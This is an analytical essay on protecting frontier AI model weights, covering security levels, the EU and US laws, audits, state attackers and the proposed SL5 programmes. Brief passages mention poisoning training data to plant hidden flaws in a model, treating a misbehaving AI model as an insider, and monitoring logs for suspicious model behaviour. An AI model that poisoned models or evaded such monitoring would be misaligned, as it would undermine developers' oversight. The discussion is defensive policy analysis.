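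ETSI's specification uses softer wording because it applies to small installations outside data centres as well as to large clusters, and a factory that runs a modest model on one machine may not need every defence. The specification is therefore a reasonable minimum for the market as a whole, but a weak guide to protecting a frontier model.

ETSI (2026) says the specification supports compliance with regulation, including the EU AI Act, but in the same document it disclaims any warranty that the specification conforms to any law. Under the Act, a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which the European Commission must request and officially reference. A technical specification like this one doesn't have that status.

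### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to protect its model weights, to describe how it protects them, or to let somebody check the protections. European law has some requirements of all three kinds, while American state laws have focused on requiring developers to describe their protections.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its preamble mentions securing the weights as one way to meet the requirement, but an engineer can't tell from the word "adequate" whether to aim for SL2 or SL4.

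The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives some of the detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The code's measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, and tighter interfaces, such as ones that limit the rate of output. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same aims.

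The register is probably the most useful item, because it should reveal stray copies. The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already free to download. The exemption makes sense if the goal is to limit theft of dangerous abilities, since a thief could download the more capable model instead.

Signatories must also get independent outside reviews of their security and report a serious breach, such as theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

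California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it requires developers to follow the framework they publish.

This gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise little. A developer can break the law by removing a hard outbound cap it committed to, but it is much harder to catch violating a commitment to "appropriate safeguards". Developers may also reasonably redact details for security, which leaves outsiders with less to compare.

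Under SB 53's duty to report incidents, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a government secretly copied a model and used it for research, the theft would probably not trigger this duty. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, slightly more than 1% of GPT-4's reported training cost.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach, so it too relies mainly on a developer's published account of its own practices. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

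Voluntary guidance can also become binding through contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that US procurement rules already require many federal contractors to apply SP 800-53, as does FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. The final version of SP 800-239 could become binding in the same way. A developer that wanted to sell to the government would then have to follow it, even without legislation. Wiley Rein helps companies comment on NIST drafts, so it has an interest in stressing the consequences, but SP 800-53 has already become binding this way.

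### Compliance as a substitute for security

Security engineers often complain that audits reward paperwork. A company can spend its budget collecting evidence for 262 controls and have less left for finding flaws that no control covers. Because an attacker needs only one route, a company that meets 261 controls but fails the one on stray copies may be no safer than one that fails 50.

Sampling also limits what an audit can show. If a developer has 1,000 servers and one holds a forgotten checkpoint, an auditor who inspects 25 at random has a 2.5% chance of choosing that server. She would learn a good deal about whether the company generally follows its rules, but very little about the single exception that a thief would look for.

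Audits also go out of date. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional auditing relies on snapshots, while AI systems and their data change constantly. They want automatic logging and continuous checks instead. These would help verify settings a computer can read, such as whether a disk is encrypted, but would be less helpful for detecting a manager who approves every request without looking at it.

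The nuclear, chemical and health care sectors have dealt with the same difficulty. RAND studied how they enforce their security standards, interviewed experts from government and industry, and identified four elements critical to both compliance and security. One concerns leadership, which fits the complaint about paperwork, since a chief executive can appoint the security officer a standard requires and still ignore her. Even so, few people would propose getting rid of inspections in these sectors.

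A second objection is that publishing the controls helps attackers. For example, a thief who reads that a standard requires video to be kept for 90 days knows to wait longer than that. The attacker gains little if the rest of the defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and a capable one could guess most of the contents of a sensible standard anyway. A list of the controls that a particular company has failed would help him far more. Regulators and auditors can publish the standard and keep those findings confidential, although an audit firm with the findings for several developers would become an attractive target.

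Without common standards, buyers and governments have very little information for judging how well developers protect their model weights. Anthropic has said that it limits outbound data but hasn't published the limit. If a competitor made the same statement, a bank choosing between them couldn't tell whether one limit was a thousand times looser than the other. An auditor could see both limits in private and confirm that stealing the weights would take more than, say, a year under either one. The bank could then compare the two developers without either revealing its limit to attackers.

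A developer that spends heavily on security currently has no good way to prove it, which is a strong reason to have standards, even imperfect ones. It is a weaker reason to trust a certificate based mainly on documents. Testing would provide better evidence, and SC-7(10) already requires regular attempts to get data out. A developer could create a dummy file as large as its compressed weights, hire outside attackers to steal it, and show the auditor how far they got. The test would cost more than a review of documents, and a failed attempt would be little evidence that a better-funded attacker would also fail, but the company would find it hard to explain away a successful one.

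## Whether frontier developers can stop state attackers

Passing an audit against RAND's SL3 standard shows little about whether a company could stop a state attacker. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its researchers thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and every model that customers reach over the internet runs on such a system.

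"Securing AI Model Weights" gives a less pessimistic assessment of the longer term. Its SL5 benchmark leaves out measures that need novel research or might prove impossible, so by the report's account the remaining work is mostly engineering. But some of that work could take years, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to finish it.

States are hard to stop partly because they prepare long before they choose a target. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND warned that the cost of breaking into a system, which security staff often use to judge its security, is misleading when the attacker is a state. A government that pays $500,000 for a web browser flaw and uses it against 50 targets spends only $10,000 on each.

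RAND's experts ranged from optimists, who thought SL3 was enough, to pessimists, who thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle the matter, because successful state attacks mostly stay secret. However, several American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, which counts against the optimists' view.

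SL4 would be worth having even if the pessimists are right. A state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal weights from a developer at SL4, and it might prefer to use that operation on something else.

SL4 looks feasible for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because confidential computing is now commercially available and an internal service can operate under a tight limit on output. But the main confidential computing products don't withstand physical attacks, and RAND's suggested output limit is far too low for a large public service. No developer appears to have claimed that it has fully reached SL4.

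### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times' report of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, told the paper that neither was fully at SL3, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said in the same report that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

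In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on SL4 and that some others were much further behind. Her estimate is about 18 months older than the newspaper's but similar, so progress may have been slow. However, Thiergart gave her own impression and the newspaper relied on two unnamed people for its rating, so neither is a measurement. A single level also omits a lot of detail, since a company might have several SL4 measures in place and still fail SL3 because of one stray copy of the weights.

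Anthropic's own account is better evidence, at least about Anthropic, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own security. In a risk report in August 2026, it acknowledged that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It also said that no other leading developer had reached the required level, a claim it had more reason to make.

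OpenAI and Anthropic have both been working to reduce insider threats. Constantin reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made a 24-year FBI veteran its head of corporate security, and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where the company develops its most advanced AI.

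Frontier developers have reason to worry about threats inside their own offices. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. Firewalls and encrypted processors don't help much against an attacker the company has hired.

### What the companies have promised

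Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, thought the developers' early commitments were far too weak. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal gangs or insiders. By his reading, OpenAI's policy at the time committed it to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

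Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific about when security had to improve. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, whatever its competitors did.

That changed in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now an industry-wide recommendation for models that could significantly help experts make new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. Its own plan for the models that automate research includes "moonshot" projects to find ways of stopping the world's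 best-resourced attackers.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses to improve its security, careless ones will set the pace of development. This is a real problem, but the careless companies can make the same argument, and then no company pauses first. The new policy is at least more candid than a promise the company might have broken under pressure. Anthropic had revised it to version 3.4 by July.

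The recommendation also looks too low. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights wouldn't help even teams backed by top-tier states cause catastrophic harm. A model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations, and RAND designed SL5, not SL4, for those. Anthropic partly avoids the difficulty by exempting attackers bound by a credible safety agreement, since they "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". But no such agreement currently binds the most capable states.

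### The SL5 draft as a programme

Thiergart and colleagues do aim for SL5 in that situation. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If each person cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), three years of staffing would take $900 million, most of the budget. The attacker doesn't need to buy much else, because the state has already spent decades building its infrastructure and access.

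The task force doesn't ask companies to operate at SL5 now. It wants them to be able to do so by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that a company can't arrange in six months:

| Part of the programme | What a developer would have to do | Why it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | House the whole network in rooms built to US government rules for secret work, with shielding against radio emissions and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time | Construction and inspection |
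| Staff | Vet people at five levels, from basic checks to interviews with them and their referees, and monitor those with the most access | The company has to build a vetting organisation and deal with employment law |
| Hardware | Keep lists of approved suppliers, test for counterfeits and tampering, and get chipmakers to add missing security features | Chips take years to design |
| Incoming data | Hold outside data in an isolated area until software and people have checked it for hidden attacks | Nobody yet has a reliable method of detection |

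The last row goes beyond theft, since someone who plants misleading text in a company's training data might be able to give a model a hidden flaw. The draft also covers research ideas and a model's outputs. It treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, but has no measures specific to that threat yet.

The staffing rules seem stricter than the five levels suggest. Every place where someone can use the isolated network has to be in a secure room, and only people vetted at the highest level may be in that room without an escort. A researcher who uses the network every day would apparently need that vetting, even if she never works with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how many people would need it.

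They list three open questions with significant consequences for the design:

- **Vetting.** They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a state, or whether it would need the government's help.
- **Hidden attacks in data.** They require companies to invest in detection, but aren't sure that it will ever work against sophisticated attackers.
- **Links between sites.** This is the doubt about long-distance connections that also hangs over multi-site training.

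If the answer to the question about links is "no", companies would be restricted in how they train models but could still protect them. A "no" on vetting would be worse, because a recruited employee can help an attacker get past many of the other defences.

### A government-backed alternative

Nevo also wants the United States to be able to reach SL5 quickly without having to operate at that level straight away. Unlike the task force, he would have the White House coordinate the work, through a two-to-three-year programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence.

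The government would start with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that can run models but not train them from scratch. If a developer discovered after training that a model was dangerous, it could move the model to one of these centres. Full-size secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them, much as they do at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

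Government agencies could also test the defences in ways that no private company can. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and stolen staff credentials. These tests would provide much better evidence of security than an audit, because the attackers would have nearly the abilities of a foreign intelligence service.

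State ownership doesn't guarantee security, as the breaches at American intelligence agencies show. It also gives one government physical control of the most capable models, which some people would consider a risk in itself. Even so, Nevo's plan is more complete than the task force's on the points where private companies are weakest. Rosen, too, thought the companies would need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government.

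### Obstacles to building it

Time is already short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the earliest year in their own target. The switch can also take up to six months, so if a company decides to switch only when a model turns out to be dangerous, a thief has that long to steal it under the old protections, and later security improvements cannot recover a stolen copy.

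Slower research may be harder to accept than the expense. Thiergart says that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity at AI companies. She also doubts that many engineers would move to a remote desert site to be near a data centre. The draft therefore allows secure offices in cities, with encrypted links to the data centres. This depends on resolving the open question about long-distance links, although an office would need to exchange far less data than a second training site.

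Competition discourages a company from accepting any of these burdens alone. If better security slows its research by a tenth, after a year it is about five weeks behind where it would have been, and its rivals benefit. If a foreign intelligence service steals the model and uses it in secret, the company may lose no customers, because most of the harm falls on other people. Nevo calls this an externality and argues that it justifies public money. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. A legal requirement would also work, and would stop any company it covers from gaining by doing less.

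Training across several sites is mainly a technical problem. A company that exchanges updates between sites every minute makes 1,440 exchanges a day, but it might make only one if couriers had to carry the updates on encrypted drives. Some forms of training might tolerate this. If a company's training can't, and it can't find enough power or chips in one place, it could have to train a smaller model or wait for a larger site.

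Private companies can't screen their staff the way governments do. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry, and many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. She would rather design new checks than exclude those people, since the country needs their skills. Nevo suggests updating employment law to allow deeper screening, as it already does for the nuclear industry. Better screening might catch an applicant with a false identity, but it is much less likely to identify someone who will give in to blackmail three years later.

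The conflict between isolation and sales may be the hardest to resolve. In RAND's SL5 benchmark, a company keeps its weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", which covers most customers. RAND said protecting models in production at SL5 needed more research. A year later, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could serve a model at all.

A company could keep its best model isolated for its own research, as the SL5 draft assumes, and sell a weaker one. But it would lose some revenue just when it had to pay for an expensive new data centre. States could still steal the weaker model, which might itself be dangerous.

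### How AI changes attack and defence

RAND's attacker classes depend heavily on how many skilled people an attacker has, and AI can now do some of those people's work. Anthropic (2026) said in September that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. If that is even partly right, criminals are gaining skills that only states used to have, and a company's defences can become inadequate even if its own systems stay the same.

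In a separate study of people who use AI for cyberattacks, Anthropic rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. The growth was mostly in activities such as stealing credentials and moving between machines on a network, which a weight thief would also need to do. The figures depend on Anthropic's own scoring and on which attackers it noticed, so they indicate the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

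AI can help a criminal group find software flaws, but it can't do everything a state can, such as placing an agent inside a company or tampering with a delivery of chips. A group with excellent AI would therefore still struggle with several of RAND's attack categories. A state that already has spies and workshops could use AI to run more operations at once, which might make its top-priority operations less rare.

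Defenders are also using AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July attack on its servers, and in a letter that month more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', as CBS News reported. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. No human team could read that many records. The log would need strong protection, because a thief could use it to find what to steal.

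Nevo expects attackers to benefit from new tools sooner than defenders. An attacker can try a new tool immediately, while a defender has to evaluate it, get approval and install it across the company. Frontier developers are better placed than most defenders because they have their strongest models before anyone else. They can use a new model to search their own code for flaws before releasing the model, but they still have to fix those flaws before an attacker with a similar model finds them.

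AI may also weaken the encryption that many of these defences rely on. In December 2026, according to Daily Sabah, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other US officials said the risk wasn't immediate and widespread. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. A thief could do the same with an encrypted backup of model weights, but this matters less than it does for diplomatic secrets because weights lose value quickly. A broken signature scheme would be urgent, however, because attestation and signed software both rely on signatures.

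### Whether protection is worth its cost

Model weights may not be worth such extensive protection, because their secrecy gives a company only a short-lived advantage. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 still trails the top closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A state could wait a few months and download a similar model for free. The ideas behind closed models also leak through conversations and departing employees, however well the company guards the weights.

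If the lead is short, though, a defence doesn't have to hold for long. In the earlier example, a thief compresses a 1 TB model to 71 GB. If the developer limits him to about 600 MB a day, the theft takes four months, and by then an open-weight model would have caught up. On this view, the short lead is a reason to prefer defences that delay theft over ones that try to make it impossible. Such a delay would not protect a model that stays ahead for longer.

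A four-month lead can also matter a great deal. When a developer gives defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Someone who steals the model in the first week takes that time away. The best closed model might also be further ahead in particular dangerous skills than it is on average.

The four-month lead could also grow if developers prevented more distillation, if the companies that publish weights stopped doing so, or if the leading companies kept their best models for internal research. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, a company could make more progress in four months than it now makes in a year.

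The claim about ideas is stronger. In its 2026 study of them, RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who steals eight months' worth of ideas could therefore train an equivalent model with half the computing power. The experts RAND consulted thought that even weak attackers could often get ideas through people, for example from a careless remark at a conference.

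But a rival that steals an idea must still train a model. If the idea halved the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, the rival would still have to spend $39 million and would need the chips and data too. Stealing the weights avoids the training altogether, which matters most to a state or criminal group that is short of chips. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that stopped guarding its weights would lose more of its ideas as well.

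RAND describes protecting ideas as harder than protecting weights but "not intractable", and says that the measures at its two lowest levels impose little burden. The main method is to divide information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, a company would have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would probably disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights does. RAND suggests that a company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its ideas.

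Thiergart gives a different answer to the claim that China will catch up anyway. She argues that when two countries are close in AI capability and AI is accelerating research, each has a stronger reason to sabotage the other. An attacker could damage a training run or subtly corrupt a model, and the victim might never make up the lost time. Security would then be worthwhile even if there were nothing left to steal. This is a good argument for controlling who can change the weights and the training data, but a weaker one for outbound caps, which don't stop an attacker from tampering with either.

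The case for SL3 is strong even with a four-month lead, because the attackers it should stop are common and the measures are known. SL4 is easy to justify for a model that could help someone make a new biological weapon, and harder to justify for one that only writes slightly better code than its open-weight rivals. For most of today's models, full SL5 would probably cost more than the losses it would prevent. But a company has to start building SL5 before it has a model that needs it. Asking a chipmaker now for better memory protection costs little, but a secure data centre costs billions even if no such model ever runs there, so a small pilot is a more sensible place to start.
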